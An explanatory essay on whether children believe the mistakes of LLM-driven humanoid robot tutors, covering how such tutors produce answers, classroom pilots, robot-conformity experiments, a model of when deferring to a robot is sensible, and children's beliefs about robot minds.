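# Children's Trust in Humanoid Robots and the Mistakes of AI Tutors

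## Robot tutors in schools and the worry about their mistakes

A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture. Many are humanoid, with a roughly human shape that usually includes a head, a face and arms. Researchers have tried social robots with children for years, using them to teach vocabulary, tell stories or run quizzes. For most of that time, people controlled every word the robots said. Either a programmer wrote the lines beforehand or a hidden operator steered the robot during the session, which is known as "Wizard of Oz" control. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of a storytelling robot for children aged four to six, points out that much of the earlier work on robots and children's learning depended on one of these methods.

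A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage, one short piece at a time, and has then been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. A social robot connected to an LLM can now talk about almost any school subject without a script, but this means no person has read its sentences before the pupil hears them.

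A robot tutor is a physical robot whose teaching dialogue comes wholly or partly from an LLM. LLMs sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, and a pupil may believe them. Whether a pupil is more likely to believe a robot than a laptop running the same model is a question about embodiment. Embodiment means having a physical body in the room with the pupil, as opposed to appearing as text, voice, video or an on-screen character.

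Robots in lessons can act as tutors, peers or novices. A tutor explains the material, asks questions and tells pupils whether their answers are right. A peer, or learning companion, works through the material alongside the child. The child teaches a novice, on the principle that explaining something is a good way to learn it. The robot's role affects what its mistakes mean. A child teaching a novice has every reason to look for errors, since correcting them is the point of the exercise, whereas a tutor is supposed to be the one correcting the child.

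### How a robot tutor produces an answer

*A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (Sievers, 2025) describes one system in enough detail to trace how it produces an answer. Sievers connected Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid robot first released in 2015, to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed, and took it to a ninth-grade biology class in Germany three times. Pupils sat facing the robot in a separate room, in groups of four or five, and talked with it about the human nervous system for about ten minutes while the rest of the class stayed with the teacher.

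A robot tutor must first pick up a pupil's speech through a microphone and decide when the pupil has finished. Pepper could not reliably tell a pause for thought from the end of an utterance, so pupils had to speak loudly, clearly and without stopping to get an answer to their whole question. This is hard for anyone who is still working out what to ask.

Speech-recognition software then turns the recording into text, but it has particular trouble with children's speech. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026) describes Pepper leading musical activities at a daycare centre in Lübeck, where the researchers added yes and no buttons to the robot's tablet for this reason. The language model usually receives only the transcribed text, and it tends to answer even when the question is incomplete. *Children's Expectations, Engagement, and Evaluation of an LLM-enabled Spherical Visualization Platform* (2026)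 reports this problem in a classroom trial of a language model connected to a spherical display. When a child moved relative to the microphone in mid-sentence, the system often caught only fragments, and the model guessed the rest.

Mishearing a child can also lead a robot to give wrong feedback. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) includes a transcript of a word-guessing game that a Furhat robot, a talking head with an animated face, played with preschool children who have language difficulties. One child gave the right word but pronounced it poorly. The software transcribed it as "dig", and the robot's reply began "Almost correct!" The researchers reasonably count this as a success, because the model treated a garbled word as a near miss and the game went on. Still, the child was told that a right answer was not quite right,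 even though the language model made no mistake about the text it received.

Next the program assembles a prompt, the full text that it sends to the model. In Sievers' system the prompt had three parts. The first was a standing instruction for GPT-4 to act as a robot teaching biology to high school students, ask the class questions, answer theirs, and break the material into small portions. The second was the teacher's own handouts on the nervous system. The third was the whole conversation so far, which the program sent again at every turn so that the model could refer back to it. The handouts keep the model close to material that a teacher has approved, but the model can still go beyond them. Sievers saw this as an advantage because pupils could ask about things the handouts left out. GPT-4 answered those questions from what it had learned in training, generally with no teacher supervising.

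The model then writes its reply, usually in a distant data centre. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (2026) reports that most social robots of this kind depend on cloud computing. This costs money, adds delay and sends children's speech to an outside company. Running the model on a small computer in or near the robot avoids much of this, but limited memory and processing power restrict the choice of model, so a school may have to accept lower accuracy in exchange for privacy.

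In the last step, speech-synthesis software reads the reply aloud while the robot gestures. In Sievers' lessons, Pepper moved its head and arms slightly all the time and added small automatic gestures to whatever it was saying. With the Furhat robot, the LLM attached an emotion label to its own text, and the label set the facial expression. *RoboGesture* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, in which software generates movements for a Unitree G1 humanoid from the sound and meaning of the synthesised speech. None of these methods checks whether the sentence is true. Unless a designer adds such a check, or the model happens to express doubt in its wording, the robot gives a wrong answer with the same voice and lively gestures as a right one.

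It is hard to say how much the faults in this chain put pupils off. Sievers had 18 pupils aged 14 to 17 rate Pepper's competence on a questionnaire with items such as "reliable" and "knowledgeable". The robot scored about 24 on a scale from 6 to 30, although it had often misheard them. He suspects that its knowledge of the subject outweighed the breakdowns in conversation. The group was small, there was no second tutor for comparison, and the questionnaire had no items about particular statements. In a quiz during the lessons, pupils judged whether the robot's statements were true or false, but Sievers does not report the scores. Some pupils asked why they should not just use their phones, which would be quicker.

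### Robots in schools so far

Robot tutors are still rare outside research projects. Altus Schools, a chain of charter schools in San Diego that takes many pupils who have fallen behind elsewhere, has one of the most ambitious pilots. It bought two ChatGPT-connected Ameca robots from the British firm Engineered Arts for $500,000. Voice of San Diego, a local news outlet whose reporter watched a lesson in June 2026, reports that they were installed in January 2026, while the Associated Press puts the roll-out in 2025. The robot is 6 feet 2 inches tall and has a grey silicone face that can frown and purse its lips. It switches between the personas of a teacher, a wellness coach, a college and career planner and a translator.

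Two middle school pupils had come to learn about Nikola Tesla from a robot playing him. The robot interrupted a girl's first question to ask what her first question was. She tried again and got an answer, but it came too fast to write down. The robot and the children kept interrupting each other for the rest of the lesson, and the pupils asked for the introduction three more times as they took notes. Those notes would have included Tesla's dates, which the robot got right, and its less accurate claim that he invented the alternating-current electrical system. Engineers in Europe were running alternating-current systems before Tesla patented his motor in 1888. At the end of the lesson, Cathryn Rambo, the chain's dean of academic studies, reminded the pupils always to fact-check what the robot tells them.

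Rambo called the lesson "clunky" and said it was the first time she had tried it. Altus hopes for better test scores but has no hard data on performance yet, and the pilot has no end date. Staff do not leave pupils alone with the robot. Its memory is erased after every interaction for privacy, so it cannot later return to something it got wrong. Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College London, told the reporter that there is no independent evidence at scale that such tools are effective or safe. Neil Selwyn of Monash University said that classroom AI tends to create work for teachers, including correcting its misstatements.

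A second American plan never reached the classroom. In June 2026 the school board in Salamanca, a small city in western New York, approved $57,590 for Sally, a seated, lifelike robot made by Realbotix, and an on-screen version of her that students could consult from their laptops. The district put the project on hold on 24 July, hours after the state's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote that her department was still concerned about the effect of a humanoid robot on a high school classroom. Manno (2026), in *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny*, reports that parents and the state teachers' union worried about students' data, more screen time and Realbotix's ties to a manufacturer of sex dolls. The union's president said that no robot could offer the human connection students need. Accuracy comes up once in Manno's report, in a Facebook comment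 that AI "gets information incorrect all the time."

Rosa's other complaint was more relevant to mistakes. The district had assured her staff that the robot would not deliver instruction, yet a presentation to the board had called it a "tutoring platform", according to Marcelo (2026), in *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher*. The superintendent gave the example of a student who asks Sally to explain what an Arduino board is, which is a request for teaching. Salamanca planned some protection against errors, though it presented the measures mainly as privacy and safety precautions. Sally would hold her information locally and have no access to the public internet or to unvetted AI services. A month later the plan was still on hold, according to Norden (2026), in *What an abandoned plan for a robot TA means for AI*, although the headline calls it abandoned.

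Elsewhere, schools have mostly hosted robots as visitors. On 11 September 2026, second-year students at Mishima Kita High School in Japan met Miroki, a humanoid that runs on ChatGPT and uses a camera to recognise facial expressions. News On Japan's *Humanoid Robot Brings AI Into the Classroom* reports that the visit was part of a compulsory civics course, in a lesson on how people and AI might live together. The robot was the topic of the lesson, and the students tested it with questions such as whether there was someone it liked.

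In late November the electronics company Honor brought two humanoids, A1 Vita Boy and D1 Flash, to a Catholic primary school in Monza, Italy, where the children questioned them, as Sala (2026) reported in *Monza*. Italpress' *Robot tra i banchi di scuola* (2026), dated 4 December, still describes Vita Boy's work beside teachers as something for the future. The robot is meant to point out a wrong sum without scolding and is designed not to work out whether a child is sad, according to Zazoom's *Arriva a scuola il robot assistente che gira tra i banchi* (2026), a short digest of Italian press reports. A machine that marks sums can let a wrong answer pass or tell a child that a right answer is wrong.

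### The worry as an argument

The concern about mistakes is easy to state loosely and hard to test in that form. Set out in steps, it has five premises:

1. LLM tutors make mistakes that pupils cannot easily see.
2. Children take humanoid robots to be knowledgeable agents.
3. They therefore accept a robot's wrong answers more than its record warrants.
4. The body adds to this, so that the same words on a screen would mislead fewer pupils.
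5. Nothing in the classroom catches the mistake.

The conclusion is that pupils taught by robots will form false beliefs, and more of them than if they had used the same LLM without a robot. Each premise could be false even if the others are true, and each supports a different part of the conclusion.

The worry about robot tutors depends both on the tutors making mistakes and on children not easily seeing them. If LLM tutors were almost always right about school subjects, or made only mistakes that a twelve-year-old would find ridiculous, children might trust robots far too much in principle but seldom be harmed by it. Putting Tesla in the wrong century is a smaller problem than giving him sole credit for alternating current, because a child is more likely to notice the first mistake.

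The claim that children see robots as knowledgeable is meant to explain why they would believe them, but that explanation could be wrong even if children do believe robots. A pupil may go along with a robot out of politeness, because the rest of the group has, or to finish the exercise. A child can also think that a robot knows a great deal and still stop believing it after hearing it make a mistake, in which case the second premise is true but the third is false. The third premise also depends on how children's trust compares with the robot's accuracy. It is sensible to believe a tutor that is right 98 times in 100, even though that means being misled twice.

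The premise that a robot's body makes a difference is the only one that concerns robots as opposed to screens, so any case against robot tutors in particular has to rest on it, at least where mistakes are concerned. If the body makes no difference, the worry applies to chatbots in general, and a school that sends back its robot but keeps its laptops has not dealt with it. The last premise is about the school more than the machine, since a teacher who is listening, a textbook, a classmate who objects or a test the following week could each correct the mistake before it becomes a lasting belief.

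An invented example shows how the robot's errors, the pupil's trust and the teacher's corrections combine. A robot makes 100 factual statements to a pupil in a week, and 4 of them are wrong. The pupil believes two of the wrong ones, and the teacher later corrects one of those, which leaves one false belief. If the robot's body led the pupil to believe three quarters of the wrong statements instead of half, an average of 1.5 false beliefs would remain each week. If the pupil still believed only half, halving the number of wrong statements would lower the total from one to 0.5, a change of the same size. A teacher who corrected nothing would raise it from one to two, a change twice as large.

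## What it means to accept a wrong answer

A pupil's false beliefs are much harder to count in an experiment than in an invented example, because researchers cannot see beliefs and have to measure something else, which they often call trust. Suppose a robot tells a girl that the capital of Australia is Sydney. She may like the robot or expect it to be right about geography. She may say "Sydney" when it asks her for the answer, write Sydney on a map she is making for a project, or still think a week later that Sydney is the capital. Any of these can happen without the others. Only the last is a retained false belief, meaning a tutor's mistake that the pupil still believes when tested later without the tutor present.

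### Liking a robot and expecting it to be right

Competence trust is the expectation that an informant, the person or machine that tells a child something, will be right. Social trust is closer to what a child feels towards a friend, and covers liking the informant and expecting it to be kind or to keep a secret.

Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, pooled 52 results from 20 studies, most of them with humanoid robots such as the small NAO. They sorted the studies' measures of trust into two kinds. Social trust included telling a robot secrets or thinking it would keep them. Competence trust included adopting the robot's name for an object, following its instructions and rating it as helpful. They put liking and friendship in a separate category. Some studies in the field didn't define trust and only asked children whether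 they would trust the robot, so a child could have been thinking about whether it would keep a secret or whether it could do a sum. Even the competence category is mixed, because a child who adopts the robot's name for an object has judged who is right, but one who follows its instructions may only be obeying.

Children can distinguish the two kinds of trust, at least when adults describe the robots to them. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed children aged six to nine pictures of NAO robots that were identical except for colour. The experimenter explained that one robot could remember things and make choices, and another could feel happiness, sadness or love. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children rated the feeling robot as nicer (2.45 against 1.94) and the thinking robot as smarter (2.28 against 1.51). They wanted to be friends with both about equally.

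In a further study, the two robots gave different names for the same unfamiliar object. From the age of about seven and a half, children chose the thinking robot's name more often than chance. When asked whose sharing they would imitate, they had no clear preference. All of this used pictures and a spoken description, so it is less informative about children who face a talking robot without being told what it is good at.

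*Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!* (2021) compared two styles of robot behaviour, one focused on avoiding losses and the other on making gains. Children liked the loss-avoiding robot slightly more, with an average rating of 4.93 against 4.66, but rated the two about the same for competence and trustworthiness. The study included only 56 children, so it could have missed a small effect on competence. Even so, a school would learn little about whether pupils would believe a robot's mistakes by asking whether they enjoyed it.

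Asking about competence is better, but it still doesn't show whether a pupil accepts a particular answer. A pupil who rates Pepper's competence highly, as the German ninth-graders did, can reject what it has just said about the spinal cord.

### Children who agreed with three robots

Repeating a robot's answer aloud may be conformity, which means changing one's answer towards someone else's. People conform either because others may know better (informational conformity) or to fit in (normative conformity). *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (2018) distinguishes compliance, where people agree in public without changing their minds, from acceptance, where they change their minds too.

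The best-known test of conformity is the line-judging task that the psychologist Solomon Asch introduced in 1951. A participant sits with several other people who are secretly working for the experimenter. Everyone looks at one target line and three comparison lines, and says aloud in turn which of the three matches the target. On most trials, called critical trials, the others all name the same wrong line before the participant answers. On the remaining neutral trials, they answer correctly. Asch's participants went along with the group on about a third of the critical trials, although a quarter of the participants never did. *The power of social influence* (2023) reports an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications.

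Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, replaced the other people with three NAO robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop, each 58 centimetres tall. They tested 43 children aged seven to nine in an empty classroom at a primary school near Plymouth, England. 21 children judged the lines alone, and 22 judged them at a table with the robots. There were 12 critical trials and 6 neutral ones. The robots always answered first, each in its own voice. To apply some social pressure, the researchers sometimes had a robot that had just spoken turn to look at the child for a second and a half.

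Children who worked alone scored 87%, and those who sat with the robots scored 75%, according to the University of Plymouth. On critical trials with the robots, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Children had two wrong lines to choose from, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. Accuracy did not fall on the neutral trials, so the robots had not simply distracted the children.

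The effect is real but smaller than some accounts suggest. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* quotes Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, who told The Verge that the children "just followed the robots". If the two scores are for the critical trials, which fits the paper's statistics, the 22 children gave about 66 wrong answers out of 264, and about 49 of these matched the robots. At the rate of children working alone, about 34 answers would have been wrong anyway, so the robots added one or two mistakes per child over 12 trials. The children, who were about eight years old, still named the right line in about three-quarters of the trials in which all three robots agreed on a wrong one.

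The researchers also tested 60 adults, in three groups of 20. One group worked alone, one sat with three people who gave wrong answers on purpose, and one sat with the three robots. The three people made adults less accurate on the critical trials, and 83% of those adults' errors matched the answers the people had given. The robots had no detectable effect. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which adults also did not conform to NAO robots, either when they judged lines or when they gave the past tense of verbs. Later results are less uniform, and *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) notes that adults have conformed to robots in some studies.

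### Whether the children believed the robots

Vollmer and colleagues treat the result as normative conformity, because the right line was supposed to be obvious. But children got about one answer in eight wrong even when they were alone, and a child who was hesitating between two lines had some reason to trust the robots' answer. The experimenter had also introduced the task as an "eye test", so a child who disagreed with all three robots might well start to doubt her eyes. If she changed her answer for that reason, the conformity was informational.

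The children may instead have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots and treated them as fellow participants. The researchers accept this possibility but still regard it as peer pressure, since robots usually belong to someone. A robot tutor would also carry the school's authority. Children can also decide that a wrong answer is part of the exercise, as the Tanzanian pupils did when they took a robot's errors for a test.

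Comparing the children with the adults does not settle the matter, partly because the two groups heard different things beforehand. The adults' information sheet described the research as being about visual discrimination in humans and robots, which gave them a reason to suspect that the robots' eyesight was being tested as well as their own. The children heard only about an eye test. Some of the difference between the age groups may come from what they were told rather than from age.

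Letting children answer in private would help to show whether they believe the robot or are only going along with it, and it is the easiest change to make to the procedure. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* (Sun and Yu, 2016) reports an experiment by Haun and Tomasello in which four-year-olds conformed to other children 31.5% of the time when they spoke aloud and 9.3% when they pointed unseen. If children conform to robots in the same way, most of the agreement in Plymouth could have disappeared had they answered in private.

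Researchers can also test whether children will act on the answer they gave. Sun and Yu describe a study by Corriveau and Harris in which preschoolers sometimes named the wrong line after a group of adults had done so. But when the same children had to pick the longest line to make a bridge for a toy rabbit, they relied on what they saw rather than the adults' answer.

Researchers also learn more if they know what each child thought beforehand. In the line task in *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions*, preschoolers first chose a line by themselves. A computer then circled the line that most children their age had supposedly picked, and they chose again. The researchers could therefore see when a child switched from a right answer to the wrong one on offer. In Plymouth, each child answered only once per trial, after the robots had spoken, so the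 researchers could compare the two groups but could not identify which answers the robots had changed.

None of these changes shows whether a belief lasts, which requires asking children again later, without the informant. Sun and Yu asked children to rate how attractive a series of faces were, showed them made-up ratings from other children, and had them rate the faces again after half an hour. Six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, moved towards the group's ratings. Another 37 six-year-olds gave their second ratings a day later. On average, their ratings rose by about 0.2 points for faces the group had rated higher and fell by about 0.1 for faces it had rated lower. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, although it was clear for faces the children had first placed in the middle of the scale. The influence came from children rather than robots, and a face has no correct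 rating, but any lesson could include the same delay.

A delayed test would tell researchers little about lines, because the children would see the lines on the screen again and could correct themselves. But a pupil who hears a school fact, such as that Tesla invented the alternating-current system, has nothing in front of her to check it against, so she has more reason to rely on the robot than the children in Plymouth did. On the other hand, those children faced three robots that always agreed, while a robot tutor usually works alone. Asch found that conformity dropped sharply when one other person disagreed with the group, and in a classroom that person could be any pupil who speaks up.

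Students who accept a robot's wrong answer may not believe it, even when there is only one robot and the task is a real school problem. In one study, 14 of 22 Swedish students, with an average age of 16.5, ended up agreeing with a Furhat robot that defended a wrong answer in geometry, although all of them had shown some grasp of the correct solution. González-Oliveras and colleagues say this is not evidence of lasting belief change. Some students may have been persuaded, and others may have wanted the argument to end.

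### What pupils say they did

Pupils can give misleading answers about whether they followed a robot. In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 pupils aged 9 to 14 played a miming game with a NAO robot at a school in Bracciano, Italy. They played in groups of four and already knew the robot from a programming project. NAO named an action, the pupils mimed it in their own way, and the robot then showed its version. Later they all performed the actions together to a well-known song. Two of the robot's four gestures were ordinary. The other two were odd: it mimed flying by gliding like a plane instead of flapping its arms, and it cheered by slowly raising one arm and saying "hurray" in a flat voice.

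In a questionnaire afterwards, 69.8% of pupils said they had imitated the robot, and another 22.2% said they sometimes had. On video, they performed the odd gestures wholly or partly as the robot did only 43.8% of the time. The robot's influence was smaller still, because pupils had already moved that way 21.5% of the time before they saw the robot do it.

The pupils may have been telling the truth. The question covered the whole game, and on the ordinary gestures they moved like the robot 98.6% of the time. Across all four gestures, they matched it about 71% of the time on average, close to the share who said yes. But nearly all of them had waved and steered an imaginary car in the ordinary way before the robot showed them how, so matching it on those gestures is not evidence of copying. Similarly, agreement on a sum that the pupil could already do is not evidence of trust.

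Pusceddu and colleagues suggest that the pupils may also have given the answer they thought was right, as they are used to doing at school, or may have taken the odd gestures for mistakes and done what they thought the robot had meant. In a lesson, a pupil who silently corrects a tutor's slip might likewise honestly report that she followed the tutor. When the first pupil to move copied an odd gesture, about 71% of the others did the same, but most did not when the first pupil ignored the robot. Some of what looks like trust in a robot may therefore be conformity with a classmate.

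### When it is sensible to defer to a robot

Overtrust means relying on an informant more than its accuracy on the task warrants. Whether a pupil overtrusts a robot depends on how often the robot is right and how often she would be right without it. Even if researchers could show that she believed one of the robot's mistakes, this would not prove that she had trusted it too much.

Let the robot be right with probability *a* and the pupil with probability *p*, and suppose that their mistakes are independent, so that one being wrong makes the other no more likely to be wrong. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give different answers 80% of the time. They can then disagree in three ways:

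- The robot is right and the pupil is wrong, with probability *a*(1 − *p*).
- The pupil is right and the robot is wrong, with probability *p*(1 − *a*).
- Both are wrong and give different answers, with probability 0.8(1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

When the two disagree, the probability that the robot is right is the first of these divided by the sum of all three:

*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*) + 0.8(1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)]

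Suppose a robot is right 98% of the time, a pupil is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the robot is right on 39.2% of questions (0.98 × 0.40), only the pupil is right on 1.2%, and they give different wrong answers on 0.64%. They therefore disagree on 41.04% of questions, and the robot is right in about 96% of those disagreements (0.392 / 0.4104). A pupil with no other way of checking should take the robot's answer. If she is right 99% of the time, the same robot is right in only about 33% of their disagreements, and she should keep her own answer.

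| How often the pupil is right alone | Robot right when they disagree | Pupil right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 15.3% | 1.4% |
| 98% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 32.9% | 66.5% | 0.5% |

The better choice changes where *p* equals *a*. Under these assumptions, a pupil who has to choose between the two answers does best to defer whenever the robot is even slightly more accurate than she is on that kind of question.

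Suppose the pupil who is right 60% of the time answers 1,000 questions and always gives way to the robot. She gets 980 right instead of 600, but she also accepts all 20 of the robot's mistakes, including about 12 on questions that she would have got right by herself. An experimenter who looked only at those 20 questions might call her gullible, although she could hardly have chosen a better policy. Similarly, a pupil who has learned from weeks of good answers to rely on a tutor may well accept all of its planted errors, the wrong answers that researchers make it give on purpose.

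A low acceptance rate does not rule out overtrust either. If a pupil who is right 99% of the time gives in to this robot in one disagreement out of four, she gives in too often, because when they disagree, her answer is twice as likely to be right as the robot's. To tell these two pupils apart, researchers need to know how each performs alone and how each responds when the robot is right. Signal detection measures make this kind of comparison.

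The formula simplifies what happens in real lessons. A pupil and a language model may both have learned the same popular myth, in which case they will agree and the pupil will have no sign that the answer is wrong. Both probabilities also change with the task. A girl who is almost certain of her seven times table but knows nothing about nerves should keep her own answer on the first and accept the robot's on the second. A robot that is right about 98% of biology facts may be much worse at judging spoken answers, which it can mishear. Pupils can also often look the answer up or ask the teacher, which is better than just choosing between their own answer and the robot's.

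The robots' record gave the children in Plymouth no good reason to defer to them. The robots were right on only 6 of 18 trials, whereas children working alone scored 87%. With three lines to choose from, two wrong answers differ about half the time, so 0.5 replaces 0.8 in the formula. The robots would have been right in only about 6 or 7 of every 100 disagreements with a child. But the children did not know this record on the first trial, when they had only their own eyesight and their assumptions about robots to go on.

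## What children think a humanoid robot knows

A pupil who meets a robot for the first time doesn't know how reliable it has been, so whether she believes it depends partly on what she thinks it is. The premise that children see humanoid robots as knowledgeable agents combines two ideas, that the robot has something like a mind and that it knows the answers. A child can hold either idea without the other. She may believe that her dog has a mind without expecting it to know arithmetic, and she may trust a calculator's answers without believing that it thinks.

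### Life, feeling, intention, thought and knowledge

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. A child may think that a robot is alive, can be sad or in pain, does things on purpose, thinks, or knows things. Some of these beliefs can be correct. A child who says a robot gets hungry is wrong, but a robot connected to an LLM can answer most questions about school subjects, so it is right in the everyday sense to say that it knows a lot.

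Researchers usually measure these beliefs by asking children questions. Brink, Gray and Wellman (2017), in *Creepiness Creeps In*, showed 240 children and teenagers aged 3 to 18 a 16-second video of a robot, then asked them yes-or-no questions such as "Does the robot think for itself?" A child who said yes then chose between a little bit, a medium amount and a lot, which gave each answer a score from 0 to 3. Three questions covered feeling (whether the robot would feel pain, fear or hunger), and three covered what psychologists call agency (whether it chose to move, thought for itself and knew good from bad). Children who scored the robot highly on one set tended to do so on the other, and the researchers averaged the two into a single "mind" score. But the correlation was only 0.49, so many children must have scored the robot much higher on one set than on the other.

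Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, examined whether Canadian preschoolers think the humanoid robot NAO is alive by asking them what is inside it. Five-year-olds correctly chose mechanical insides, while three-year-olds chose mechanical and biological insides equally often.

Intention is harder to ask about. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about NAO, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. In one scenario, the machine was doing the single harmless thing that someone had programmed it to do. About 69% of the children said that NAO was doing it on purpose, and 54% said that it could have chosen to do something else. Older children were more likely to say "on purpose" but less likely to say that a machine had a choice. The researchers point out that "on purpose",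 when said of a machine, may simply mean "by design". Without the question about choice, their results might have suggested that children attribute more intention to machines as they grow up, rather than less.

Neither set of scores covers knowledge of facts. The closest item, whether the robot knows good from bad, is about morals. A child who gives NAO a high score for mind has therefore said that it thinks and chooses, but not that it knows facts such as the capital of Australia. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, separately asked children to rate whether NAO "knows the answers to a lot of questions" as not at all, a little bit or a lot.

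### How these beliefs change with age

Children attribute fewer human qualities to machines as they get older. In the interviews about NAO, Alexa and Roomba, scores for thinking, choosing and knowing good from bad fell by about 0.16 points with each year of age. NAO's average was 1.19 on the scale from 0 to 3, so a steady decline would take it from about 1.75 at age four to about 0.6 at age eleven. Scores for pain, hunger and other experiences were lower, averaging 0.83 for NAO, and fell faster with age.

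The trend extends to children younger and older than those interviewed. Brink and colleagues cite one experiment in which three-year-olds thought a robot dog could see and be tickled, and another in which fifteen-year-olds were less likely than nine- and twelve-year-olds to believe that a robot called Robovie had interests or emotions or could be a friend.

NAO's human shape seems to have affected children's beliefs about feeling more than their beliefs about thought. They credited it with more experiences than Alexa, a voice in a grey cylinder, but rated the two about the same for mind (1.19 and 1.06). The videos may have raised Alexa's rating for mind, because they showed Alexa answering a man's questions and NAO reciting lines from a film. Children also thought it almost equally wrong to hit or shout at NAO, Alexa or the vacuum cleaner, so how gently a class treats its robot is poor evidence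 of what the pupils think it knows.

As children get older, they seem to become more particular about which human qualities make a robot smart, rather than simply thinking that robots know less. In Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's study of six- to nine-year-olds, older children gave lower smartness ratings than younger children to a robot that could only feel emotions and to one that could only feel hunger, pain or tiredness. They did not give reliably lower ratings to a robot that could think, remember and make choices.

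### When a robot looks too human

Adults tend to like robots that look somewhat human but find very human-like ones unsettling, an effect known as the "uncanny valley". If children react the same way, a lifelike robot might put them off instead of winning their trust.

Brink and colleagues showed children Kaspar, a robot with a human-like face. Half the children saw it from the front, and half saw it make the same head movement from behind, where only wires and electrical parts were visible. The researchers asked the children whether the robot was nice or creepy and whether it made them feel weird or happy. At ages four and eight, the face made no reliable difference. From about nine, children found the human-like view creepier, and the gap was about three times as large at sixteen. Small children did understand the words. When shown an ordinary toy and a strange one, 19 of 20 three-year-olds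 picked the strange one as creepy.

The discomfort starts late, which suggests that children acquire it as they learn what to expect of machines. Up to the age of nine, children who thought the robot had more of a mind found it less creepy. From ten onwards, this link was no longer reliable. In BOLD's *The social robot teacher*, Kimberly Brink said that designers might want more agent-like robots for younger children but should be careful about using them with older ones.

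The age of nine comes from one robot and one pair of questions, and other materials may give a different result. *The uncanny valley effect in typically developing children* (2018) used still pictures of faces. As the faces became more realistic, typically developing children's liking for them first fell and then rose, but autistic children's liking stayed about the same. This matters for schools because some have used NAO with autistic pupils since 2013, according to BOLD.

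NAO, which has a simplified plastic face, scored low for creepiness at every age. Most experiments on children's trust use NAO, so their results may not apply to a robot like Ameca, which some pupils at Altus Schools called "creepy". A fictional story on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, describes a class of eleven-year-olds who hate their very human-like robot, hit it and learn little from it. According to the post, research shows that older children are less willing to learn from robots. Brink and colleagues measured how children felt about Kaspar, but did not test whether they believed what it said. Since children can separate liking a robot from expecting it to be right, a pupil might find Ameca creepy and still copy down what it says about Tesla.

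### Whether children believe a robot because it has a mind

Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, reported that three-year-olds trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one. According to Young (2020), in *What makes a good robot teacher?*, sixty children watched videos of a woman sitting between a purple NAO robot and an orange one. She asked the robots to name familiar things like a hairbrush and a teddy bear, and one robot was always right while the other was always wrong. The robots then gave different made-up names for an unfamiliar object, such as "gobi" and "danu", and the child said which name was correct. Most children sided with the robot that had been accurate, and this preference was stronger among those who thought the robots could think and make decisions.

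The two robots differed only in colour and accuracy, so every choice in favour of the accurate one was also a rejection of the other. Children who credited the robots with minds paid more attention to which one had been right, rather than simply believing robots more. The result therefore does not prove that a human-like mind makes a robot more believable. This attention to accuracy should protect a pupil whose robot tutor makes repeated mistakes, but the result does not show whether she would believe the first mistake.

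Brink and Wellman also tested another 47 three-year-olds with faceless machines that looked a little like plastic sea urchins. The machines had the same robotic voice as the robots, but the children watched a hand pull a string to start it. The children noticed which machine had named the familiar objects correctly, but they did not consistently prefer it for new names. Unlike with the robots, it made no difference how much agency the children attributed to the machines.

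Brink and Wellman conclude that agency is critical to whether young children trust a robot, but any of several other differences might explain the result. The machines had no faces and did not interact with the woman. A pull-string also suggests a toy that plays recordings, and a child could reasonably think that one correct recording is no reason to trust the next.

In a 2024 experiment with older children, Flanagan and colleagues did not find the same link between thinking a robot has a mind and believing what it says. They had 168 children aged four to seven play a word-guessing game over video with either a NAO robot or a woman. The partner suggested one of three made-up names for an unfamiliar object, and the child then chose a name. Children who thought NAO knew the answers to a lot of questions followed its suggestions more often, but those who thought it could think, or could tell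 good from bad, did not. The researchers asked children what they thought of NAO after the game, so some may have decided that it knew a lot because they had been following its suggestions.

Brink and Wellman counted how often children preferred an accurate robot to an inaccurate one, while Flanagan and colleagues counted how often children went along with a single robot, whether it was right or wrong. The second measure is closer to the worry about robot tutors, and only children's beliefs about the robot's knowledge predicted how often they went along with it.

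Children who understand minds better can be less inclined to trust an accurate robot. In *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Mao (2025) tested 107 Chinese children aged four to six, who heard conflicting claims from a NAO robot and a person. When the robot was the accurate one, children who scored higher on tests of understanding human and artificial minds were less likely to prefer it. When the person was accurate, the scores made no difference. Mao interprets this as caution about robots, though these children also gave more credit to a person who had been wrong.

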